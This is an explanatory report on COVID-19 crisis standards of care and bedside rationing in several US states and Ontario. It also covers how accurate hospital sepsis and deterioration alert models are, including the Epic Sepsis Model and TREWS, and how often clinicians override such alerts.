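Nine state governments did declare crisis standards, as described earlier. ASPR TRACIE counted 42 that did not, including Washington DC, although at least 39 of them had crisis conditions at some point. The Network for Public Health Law lists these actions among others:

| State | Date | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | April 2020 | Ordered its health department to adopt and activate the state's crisis plan |
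| Arizona | June 2020 | Activated crisis standards and let hospitals decide whether to use them |
| New Mexico | December 2020, October 2021 | Activated crisis standards, and later ordered hospitals to apply them |
| Idaho | September 2021, January 2022 | Activated crisis standards statewide, and later in three health districts |
| Alaska | September and October 2021 | Directed hospitals to activate crisis standards, alone or with the state, then activated state strategies for scarce resources |
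| Colorado | November 2021, January 2022 | Activated crisis standards for hospital staffing, then for emergency medical services |

(The Network dates Idaho's statewide declaration to January 2021. This appears to be a misprint, since the web address of the declaration dates from September.)

Arizona had a detailed protocol ready. Under the updated version, *COVID-19 Addendum* (Arizona Department of Health Services, 2021), treating clinicians present the medical facts and then withdraw from the decision. A triage officer decides who gets the resource, and the attending physician can't overrule it. A clinician or relative may appeal a score that seems inaccurate but not the criteria themselves, and the hospital can refuse an appeal if there is no time for one.

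These powers apparently went unused for ventilators. The National Academy of Medicine reported in August 2021 that Arizona and New Mexico had left ventilator triage to individual hospitals, and that none seemed to have carried it out. This is the best available evidence that no patient in either state had lost a ventilator because of a score by then, but it is a brief statement in a national review, not backed by an audit of patients' records. It also predates New Mexico's second order and the declarations in Idaho and Alaska.

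Butler, Wightman and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians in four states, including four in Idaho, between December 2020 and December 2021 for *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (2023). One Idaho clinician said that the hospital never activated its triage committee and that beds went to whoever came first, or to "who was just lucky enough to get that first phone call in." Another had helped write the state's guidelines so that no single clinician would carry the distress of these decisions. This clinician said that in practice the person at the bedside did the triage and rationing alone.

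The Idaho interviews also describe a doctor at a large hospital who had to choose between admitting patients from the emergency department and accepting transfers from small rural hospitals. The usual triage scores do not address this choice. A less sick patient four hours away could be in more danger than a sicker one who had already arrived, but SOFA measures organ failure, not distance from an intensive-care unit. Another clinician offered to treat a rural patient in a hallway if necessary, but the transfer center's supervisor refused after two hours. The supervisor had in effect decided who would get dialysis, without a score or a triage officer. The clinician was "pretty sure" that patients were dying in small rural hospitals, though the study did not trace what happened to them.

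The four accounts show that care could still be rationed at the bedside after a statewide declaration. They don't represent every hospital in Idaho, and another hospital may have used its committee. One of the four people also doubted that the declaration would protect doctors in court and didn't want to test it.

There is less evidence from Alaska. The state's largest hospital activated its own crisis standards, according to *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions*, a report from ASTHO, the national association of state health officials. The state's orders gave hospitals a basis for rationing, but neither those orders nor the national reviews show whether any patient was refused treatment because of a score. ASPR TRACIE found that triage of critical-care resources was never systematically required during the pandemic, so any scoring was probably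 left to individual hospitals.

### Who would have scored patients in Minnesota

If Minnesota had declared crisis standards of care, very different people would have made triage decisions at different hospitals. Riggan, Kesler and colleagues (2024) surveyed hospitals between July and September 2020 for *Minnesota Hospitals’ Plans for Implementing Statewide Guidance*. Of the 23 hospitals they invited, 14 replied, including hospitals in all nine of the state's major health systems.

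Five hospitals planned to have the electronic health record calculate SOFA scores automatically. Others assigned the calculation to bedside clinicians, a research nurse, the triage team or an ethics triage officer, and some combined several of these. Hospitals also differed in how they planned to judge chronic illness and how long a patient would need a ventilator. At two affiliated hospitals, specialists who normally check medical documentation would have identified chronic illnesses. One hospital planned to ignore chronic illness because it is more common in disadvantaged groups.

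A patient's SOFA score could depend on whether software or a clinician calculated it. Suppose doctors sedate a patient who was fully alert. If the calculator in her medical record uses her Glasgow Coma Scale score of 3 after sedation, it adds 4 points to her SOFA score for brain function. A bedside nurse who uses her condition before sedation adds none. Several hospitals planned to have a nurse or doctor enter this part of the score by hand, and some respondents doubted that automated scores would handle missing data correctly.

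The state's own documents were also inconsistent. Its ethics guidance instructed hospitals to consider only whether a patient would survive to leave the hospital, while its clinical instructions at the time also included survival over the next two years. Under the ethics guidance, triage teams were not meant to see patients' demographic details, but eight of the 14 hospitals planned to give every team member full access to medical records.

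All 14 hospitals would have allowed patients, their representatives or the bedside team to appeal. Most planned a separate appeals or review team, but at one hospital the chief executive or a deputy would have ruled on the appeal. Riggan and colleagues invited people who had taken part in statewide planning, so other hospitals may have been less prepared.

Minnesota never triggered crisis standards, although some of its hospitals had severe shortages in 2020 and 2021. A Minnesota clinician in the 2023 interviews had two patients waiting for a single place in a long-term acute care hospital. The clinician chose the patient who was about 50 over the one who was 80, and said there "wasn't a ton of thought." The younger patient seemed more likely to recover with rehabilitation, so the choice may have been reasonable. Still, one person made it immediately, without the review the surveyed hospitals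 had planned.

### Ontario's preparations

In May 2021, the number of patients on ventilators in Ontario's intensive-care units reached 180 percent of the pre-pandemic average, and the province told hospitals to prepare to apply the Emergency Standard of Care. The province never activated the standard, and no formal triage system was used anywhere in Canada. *Understanding the physician and administrator experience*, by Heidinger, Downar and colleagues, draws on interviews with 11 physicians and 10 administrators who worked on the preparations.

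The hospital leaders said the hardest part was administrative. They needed staff schedules, forms, arrangements for nights and weekends, and a current map of free intensive-care beds. Smaller hospitals were less prepared and had more trouble finding people for after-hours work and triage committees. Rehearsing the whole process helped people at some hospitals feel ready.

The work was harder because the province had not released the policy publicly, and some staff learned of changes from the news before their managers told them. Some hospitals also delayed training to avoid distressing staff about something that might never happen, but the delay would have left staff less time to learn the rules if it did.

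Participants foresaw disputes about authority. Some physicians might refuse to apply the standard on grounds of conscience, which would leave more of the burden on hospitals that followed it. Staff didn't know whether there would be an appeals process or how fast it would work. Some participants feared that a hospital would turn a patient away while another hospital still had room.

Almost all of the planners were troubled that doctors could withhold intensive care but could not withdraw it without consent unless the province issued an emergency order. They argued that patients already in intensive care would escape triage, while new patients with a better chance of survival would be turned away. Maryland's forum participants had tended to see withdrawing care as worse than withholding it, so planners and the public may disagree about this.

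Two of the study's authors had helped write the standard and were among the people interviewed, though they did not read or code the transcripts. No patients or relatives took part.

### Why officials didn't declare a crisis

Cuomo said he aimed to obtain enough ventilators that nobody would have to ration them. Vicki Sakata, an emergency physician who helped develop Washington State's plan, told Michigan Public that states should do everything they can to avoid declaring a crisis. Once a state permits rationing, a hospital might turn to it before trying every transfer. The National Academy of Medicine found that some places had declared crisis standards before making full use of transfers, although none of them performed overt triage afterward.

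Officials also had political reasons to wait. Fins suggests that it was easier for New York's leaders to add capacity than to admit that resources were limited. Matthew Wynia, an ethicist quoted by Strosberg, said that nobody wants to be accountable for tragic decisions, so the decisions "roll downhill" to the bedside doctor, who can't refuse to make them. New York's health department never explained why it did not act, so any account of its motives is inference.

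The department also had a scientific reason for hesitating. Under its guidelines, which were designed for influenza, clinicians would reassess patients after two or three days, but COVID-19 patients could need a month to recover and come off a ventilator. Fins recalls that the department's discussions in March 2020 were moving toward longer intervals. With that change, officials would have had to impose an untested version of the rules during the surge.

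Later evidence supports their caution. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied the 2015 rules to 674 patients from that spring. Of the patients who would have been refused a ventilator or lost one, 44.4 percent would have survived with it, compared with only 34.8 percent of the newly intubated patients who received a reallocated ventilator. Following the rules exactly might therefore have led to more deaths, although the simulation did not compare them with the informal choices doctors were making.

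Another objection was that the guidelines could discriminate against disabled people. Fins took this seriously but thought unregulated triage was the greater danger, since biased decisions could escape legal oversight. Civil-rights officials could make Tennessee remove exclusions from its plan because they were in writing, which would not have been possible with a doctor's unstated assumptions.

Patients may not know that rationing has occurred. One doctor in the 2020 interviews told a man that he was "too stable for dialysis right now," although in normal times he would already have had it twice. The doctor then explained that the hospital was overwhelmed, and the man was angry but had no formal way to object. Another doctor suggested that a family forgo dialysis and deliberately didn't mention the shortage. Bedside judgments are also hard for researchers to evaluate. Researchers compared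 SOFA scores with outcomes, but a bedside judgment often leaves no score to compare.

These are strong reasons to make rationing visible, but Idaho's experience suggests that a declaration alone won't achieve that. Butler and colleagues doubt that even the best planning could eliminate bedside decisions, and want frontline clinicians to help run the response. *Crisis Standards of Care Lessons from New York City Hospitals' COVID-19 Experience* (Toner, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020), which drew on consultations with the city's intensive-care directors, recommended quick, formal declarations that specify which resource is short. Colorado later made similar declarations for staffing and emergency medical services, but neither covered ventilators.

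## How sepsis and deterioration alerts work and how often they are right

Doctors who rationed care at the bedside during COVID-19 usually had no triage score to follow or override. But in ordinary hospital work, software sends clinicians warnings day and night, including alerts for sepsis and general deterioration. A doctor who dismisses an alert may be overlooking a patient in danger or sparing someone unnecessary antibiotics. Which is more likely depends on how often the alerts are right.

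### Why hospitals try to detect sepsis early

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is hard to recognize in its first hours. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that early symptoms can be especially misleading in patients who are elderly, have weak immune systems or have several other diseases. Treatment is mainly antibiotics and support for the circulation, such as intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality. Much of that research is observational, so it can't establish exactly how many lives an earlier warning would save.

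To test an alert, researchers need a rule for deciding who had sepsis. The most common one, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in SOFA, the organ-failure score that many triage protocols use. Researchers usually infer that clinicians suspected an infection if they ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes in blood or another body fluid. A patient whose creatinine rises from 1.0 to 2.0 mg/dL gains 2 SOFA points, but counts as a sepsis case only if clinicians also order a culture and antibiotics.

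In every accuracy figure based on Sepsis-3, a correct sepsis alert counts as a false alarm if a doctor wrongly dismisses it and never treats the infection.

### From the medical record to an alert

The Epic Sepsis Model is perhaps the most widely installed machine-learning model in health care, according to Dutta and colleagues. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health records and had 41 percent of the inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic released the first version of the model in 2018 and the second in 2022.

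According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), version 2 uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidate variables, including the patient's age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medications. Every 15 minutes, the software combines the latest values into a score from 0 to 100, and it issues an alert if the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold.

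A hypothetical 70-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery in a hospital where the alert threshold is 25. At 2:00 his score is 12. A nurse records a faster pulse, and at 2:15 the score is 19. At 3:00 a blood test shows that his creatinine has doubled, the score reaches 31, and an alert prompts the nurse to check him for sepsis. She may call a doctor, who can order cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, which often rises when the circulation is failing. Or she may conclude that he is in pain and dehydrated, and close the alert.

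The score is useful only for ranking patients, so the man's 31 does not mean that he has a 31 percent chance of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that even among patients with very high scores, fewer than half had it. Each hospital therefore has to decide how high a score justifies an interruption. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. At the University of Michigan, a hospital operations committee set the first version's threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

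### Fixed rules and learned models

Older sepsis alerts apply a rule that clinicians can check by hand. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a 285-bed community hospital. A warning popped up when a patient had a sign of organ dysfunction and met at least two of the four criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, which cover temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count.

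Such a rule is transparent but crude. It counts a pulse of 91 the same as a pulse of 140, but doesn't count a pulse of 90 at all. Surgery, pain and many other illnesses can also push two of the measurements past their limits.

A learned model derives its weights from data on past patients. The first Epic Sepsis Model used a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a risk. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. It can therefore treat a fast pulse differently in a patient with a normal blood count than in one whose kidneys are failing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds that learned models can pick up changes over time before any single measurement crosses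 a fixed limit.

### Pop-ups and the TREWS page

The community hospital replaced its pop-up alert with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model from Johns Hopkins University. One physician had found the old alert "irritating" because it showed a prompt for another lactate test every time someone opened the chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

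TREWS gives each alert its own page in the patient's record, with sections for the nurse's assessment, the doctor's evaluation, and treatment. The doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives, and can order treatment on the same page. The page lists the measurements behind the alert, with a star beside the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value with the average for all patients and calculating how much the predicted risk changes.

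After hearing from clinicians, the designers also set TREWS to alert only after a patient shows a sign of organ dysfunction. This shortens the advance warning, but a doctor who goes to the bedside then has something to confirm or rule out.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS issued 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters and caught 82 percent of sepsis cases. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. Henry and colleagues could not compare this rate with the old pop-up's, but they cite research at other hospitals in which fewer than 20 percent of patients flagged by similar rules had sepsis. Clinicians had already seen the TREWS alert when they confirmed sepsis, which may have influenced their diagnosis.

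### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures. The AUC (called AUROC in many of these studies) measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it.

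The model flagged nearly one in five patients, and only 12 percent of those had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and doctors had already begun treating many of the patients it did catch. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to how Epic had defined sepsis. The company had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened. He said Epic had in effect built a model that predicted when clinicians would notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

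The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the order raises the score at 12:20, and the patient formally meets the sepsis criteria at 1:00. A simple evaluation would count this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes early, although the doctor had already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the data used to make the prediction contain information about the answer.

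Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. They evaluated the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left the hospital | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
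| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment, such as orders for antibiotics, fluids, cultures or lactate tests, appeared before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before clinicians acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. An alert that comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis may still speed up the next step, but it can't identify a patient whom everyone has missed.

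The first version did poorly elsewhere too. Patel and colleagues combined results from 11 sites and calculated an average AUC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. More than 100 health-care organizations were still using that version in August 2025.

### Version 2 in four health systems

By then, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had installed version 2. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained the model on its own past patients. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each threshold at the score that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases before onset.

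| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis correctly left unflagged | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. With the same 60 percent target, only 7 to 14 percent of the patients version 1 flagged had sepsis.

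The thresholds differ because each is the score that 60 percent of a health system's sepsis patients reached before they became septic. That score was 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan. Michigan would have missed more than 40 percent of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the model performed so differently. It seems better at detecting infections patients arrive with than sepsis that begins in the hospital. At Emory, 72 percent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at Michigan. The Michigan and Oregon data also came only from large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Retraining may also have changed what the scores mean, so a score of 30 may not represent the same risk at every hospital. The study did not measure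 how much each factor contributed.

The 60 percent figure excludes patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of Michigan's cases (0.6 × 0.7).

### Why most alerts are false

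At Michigan's threshold, the model left 83 percent of patients without sepsis unflagged, yet only 13 percent of its alerts were correct because sepsis is uncommon. If 4 percent of patients have sepsis, 1,000 encounters include 40 with sepsis and 960 without. The model flags 24 of the 40 (60 percent) and about 163 of the 960 (17 percent), so 24 of about 187 alerts are correct.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
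|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| No alert | 16 | 797 | 813 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, is 24 ÷ 187, or about 13 percent. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, specificity is the share of other patients it does not flag, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have sepsis. If prevalence doubled to 8 percent, the same model would be right in about 23 percent of alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four systems but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

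If each check takes ten minutes, staff will spend about 31 hours on these 187 patients, including 27 hours on false alarms. A clinician who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 87 percent of the time but miss all 24 cases. A high rate of correct dismissals is therefore weak evidence that clinicians are choosing well.

The lack of an alert isn't very informative either. About 98 percent of the unflagged patients don't have sepsis, compared with 96 percent of all patients.

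### Repeated alerts and silencing

These calculations count each patient once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. The typical Michigan patient received 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold separately, they found that staff would have to review or silence 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

Tuttle and colleagues made the same comparison in 31,951 hospitalizations at three Massachusetts hospitals, using a threshold of 25. With one result per patient, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about 6 false alarms for each correct one. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each correct one. The hospitals used Epic's general version without retraining it, which may have made both results worse. The hourly figures are probably closer to what a nurse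 on a ward experiences.

Many hospitals silence further alerts for a patient for several hours after one appears. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, although it can't make them more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that it can also suppress useful warnings. For example, if a false alarm at 8:00 silences the system until 4:00 and sepsis begins at 3:00, a useful warning at 1:00 never appears. When they simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. A hospital that silences alerts only after someone has examined the patient might miss fewer of these warnings, but Tuttle and colleagues did not test that.

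### Patients who are harder to rank

The Massachusetts study also shows that one threshold can produce different errors in different age groups. Among patients over 69, the model caught 67 percent of sepsis cases but flagged 32 percent of the patients without sepsis. Among those under 34, it caught only 35 percent of cases and flagged fewer than 1 percent of the patients without sepsis. A doctor on a geriatric ward would therefore see many false alarms, while a doctor treating young adults would see few alerts but could take less reassurance from not seeing one.

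The model is also worse at distinguishing between patients who are all seriously ill. Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained version in 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. The overall AUC was 0.89, but about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by patients who then went home. Among emergency patients who were admitted, the AUC was 0.75. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. SOFA had a similar weakness among COVID-19 patients who needed ventilators.

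The share of flagged patients who have sepsis also depends on how sepsis is defined. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, it was 11.4 percent under Sepsis-3, 6.8 percent under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality, and 5.9 percent under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

### Whether version 2 copies clinicians' suspicions

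Wong and colleagues tested whether version 2 still relied on clinicians already suspecting sepsis, the problem that had undermined the first version. They counted a prediction as correct only if it came before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell only slightly, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. When the model caught a case, the median warning before clinicians acted was 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan. Version 2 therefore seems to find signs of sepsis that don't depend on a doctor's suspicion.

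Clinicians in this study saw the alerts, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help a patient qualify as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the hospitals installed version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided the problem, with mixed results. Excluding scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC under Sepsis-3, but excluding those after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues still conclude that performance did not deteriorate significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis. Another measure, which summarizes the share of flagged patients who have sepsis across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, possibly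 because sepsis was more common among the patients who remained in the comparison. This makes the fall in AUC hard to interpret.

A warning that comes hours before the formal onset of sepsis may still come after a doctor would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* found that 153 clinicians, shown descriptions based on eight real cases, would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

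### The Epic Deterioration Index in COVID-19

Epic also sells a more general warning tool, the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines a patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and other information into one score for the risk of dying on a ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Hospitals began using it for COVID-19 patients before anyone had published an independent test. According to KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020), dozens of hospitals were doing so by April 2020 because doctors felt they couldn't wait months or years for validation. Epic reported that 21 organizations had applied it to more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients.

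Later tests gave inconsistent results. Patel and colleagues list two studies of COVID-19 patients at the University of Michigan, one with 392 patients and an AUC of 0.79 and the other with 607 patients and an AUC of 0.80. A third study, with 500 patients, found an AUC of 0.63. The difference is too large for chance alone to explain. The average across all kinds of patients was 0.79.

These AUCs are mostly higher than the 0.59 that Raschke and colleagues found for SOFA before intubation, but they don't show that the index would be better for allocating ventilators. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), for example, studied patients outside intensive care, who varied more in how sick they were. A high score also doesn't settle who should have priority, because the patient may urgently need intensive care or may die even with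 it. A triage officer would treat those two cases very differently.

A shortage would also distort the outcome the index predicts. A patient who needs intensive care but can't get a bed is never transferred, so unless he dies, researchers may record the warning as a false alarm.

Some hospitals used models to prepare for scarcity. The Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that 12 of 26 respondents had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. Some of the hospitals' own tools helped determine which patients to contact first about antibody treatment, and others helped determine which patients to enroll in home monitoring. The main reported use of the Deterioration Index was to identify patients who needed closer observation. This use directs nurses' and doctors' attention, which is also scarce,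 but none of these accounts describes a hospital using the index to decide who got a ventilator or an intensive-care bed.

### Whether alerts save lives

An accurate alert helps only if it leads to better treatment. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 reduced deaths, and Singla and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet shown that real-time sepsis models consistently benefit patients.

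Dutta and colleagues found one study suggesting that the first Epic model improved outcomes. After a hospital introduced alerts based on the model, the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis fell by 44 percent. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so the drop could reflect staff recording more mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases and 20 deaths in one year. After it installs an alert, staff look harder for sepsis and record 150 cases and 21 deaths. The death rate falls from 20 to 14 percent even if the extra cases were mild and the alert prevented no deaths.

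A randomized trial avoids this problem by showing alerts for some patients and hiding them for others. Tarabichi and colleagues published one in 2022, set in an emergency department, in which a sepsis warning system designed to speed up antibiotics alerted pharmacists as well as treating clinicians. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but measuring the effect on deaths takes far more patients than measuring the effect on antibiotic timing. Between 7 and 12 percent of the sepsis patients in the version 2 study died in the hospital. A trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10 to 9 percent. The four health systems in the version 2 study recorded 7,401 sepsis cases in total.

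## How often clinicians override software and when they are right to

The override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that clinicians override. A high rate can mean that clinicians are neglecting patients in danger, that most of the tool's warnings are false, or that the tool keeps repeating them.

### Counting alerts or counting patients

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a sepsis alert at Penn State's medical center in Hershey, Pennsylvania, that appeared every time a clinician opened the chart of an adult who met its criteria. If clinicians open one patient's chart ten times in a day, click past such an alert nine times, and use it once to order treatment, the override rate is 90 percent when the hospital counts alerts and zero when it counts patients.

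Alerts can also repeat because of paperwork. In the intensive-care unit of Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, the sepsis alert kept returning until the bedside nurse filled in a second screening form exactly as the software required. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that alerts there fired more than twice as often as desirable, and that routine breathing treatments set off about 15 percent of them.

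Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that staff at another major hospital system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. He cites Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), who compared six deterioration scores at Yale New Haven Health in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. The main text of their article does not contain the figure, so readers cannot use it to check the denominator.

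The figure seems to come from a webinar a month later. According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven, said that the Epic model had issued more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff had acknowledged 13 percent of them. Johnson was well placed to know, but AgileMD sells eCART, the tool Yale adopted, and Sepsis Alliance (2024) thanks the company for supporting the webinar. The recap doesn't explain what counted as acknowledging an alert or how many of the alerts were repeats.

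Johnson also reported that nurses completed the required checks for more than 90 percent of patients with high eCART scores. This figure can't be compared directly with the 13 percent, because it is a share of patients and the 13 percent is a share of alerts. If software fires eight alerts for each patient and staff acknowledge one of them, they have responded to every patient but acknowledged only 12.5 percent of the alerts.

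### Several override rates from the same TREWS records

The record is much clearer for TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system described earlier, which puts an icon beside the patient's name instead of interrupting the doctor with a pop-up. According to Henry and colleagues, clinicians evaluated 53 percent of its alerts within an hour, 73 percent within three hours and 89 percent eventually. Most other systems either have reported response rates of only 6 to 45 percent or need dedicated staff to handle alerts.

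Since clinicians confirmed only 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated, as noted earlier, the same records give several different override rates:

| What counts as an override | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Alerts that clinicians evaluated | 62% |
| Dismissal | All alerts | 56% |
| Dismissal or no evaluation at all | All alerts | 66% |
| No evaluation within three hours | All alerts | 27% |

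Staff responded to 89 percent of alerts but did not confirm two-thirds of all alerts, so an administrator could accurately cite the first figure and a critic the second.

Whether doctors evaluated a TREWS alert promptly depended more on the doctors than on the patients. Among patients with sepsis, prompt evaluation was about 22 percent more likely if the doctor worked in the emergency department, and also if the doctor had recently answered another alert. It was less likely if the unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

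### Medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department

Hospitals have much longer experience with alerts about prescriptions. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul from July 2016 to December 2017. Its software checked each order for problems such as a wrong dose, an allergy or a danger in pregnancy. Doctors entered 748,339 medication orders and received 102,887 alerts. They overrode 65,616 of these alerts (63.8 percent), or about 9 per 100 orders.

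The warnings appeared as a line of text in the order form, and doctors could continue without clicking anything, so the researchers had to infer the overrides. In most cases, they counted an override if the doctor completed the order without changing it. For a warning about two drugs interacting, they counted one if the doctor ordered both. Two clinicians checked a sample against patients' charts and found that this method was right 95 percent of the time.

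The method can't distinguish a doctor who considered an alert and rejected it from one who never noticed it. If doctors noticed only 60 percent of the alerts, and changed an order only after noticing an alert, they overrode about 40 percent of the alerts they noticed.

The rate varied with the doctor, the patient and the warning:

| Group | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Residents (doctors in training) | 64% |
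| Senior faculty | 56% |
| Most urgent patients | 57% |
| Least urgent patients | 69% |
| Patients with cuts | 86% |
| Dose warnings | 65% |
| Allergy warnings | 52% |

Experienced doctors overrode alerts less often in this study, although Yoo and colleagues point out that people usually expect them to override more because they already know what the alert tells them. But faculty received fewer than 2 percent of the alerts and may have prescribed for unusual cases. The lower override rates for urgent patients and allergies suggest that doctors paid more attention when a mistake could do more damage. The chart review checked only whether doctors had overridden an alert, not whether they were right to, so the 63.8 percent could include many sensible or many dangerous decisions.

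### Why clinicians dismiss sepsis alerts

Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago, which used the first version of Epic's sepsis model. They gave four main reasons for dismissing an alert:

- it conflicted with their own assessment of the patient
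- someone was already evaluating the patient for sepsis
- it interrupted urgent care
- they were not on the team responsible for the patient

Clinicians who dismiss an alert are disagreeing with the software only when the alert conflicts with their own assessment. In other cases, the alert may have been correct but come too late, at a bad moment or to the wrong person. A more accurate model would not prevent those dismissals, but better timing and routing might.

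The interviews also suggest that people who saw the alert more often liked it less. All five people who saw it once a day or less viewed it positively, compared with one of the five who saw it several times a day. Users could not reopen an alert after closing it, and the alert did not clearly show why it had fired, so nurses had trouble discussing it with doctors.

The Penn State survey puts rough numbers on similar complaints. Hijjawi and Ssentongo received answers from 92 of the hospital's 673 trainee doctors in March 2022. They asked the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful to say why:

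| Reason | Share of the 67 |
|---|---|
| It fired for patients who clearly did not have sepsis | 75% |
| The patient was already receiving treatment for sepsis | 69% |
| It fired too often | 67% |
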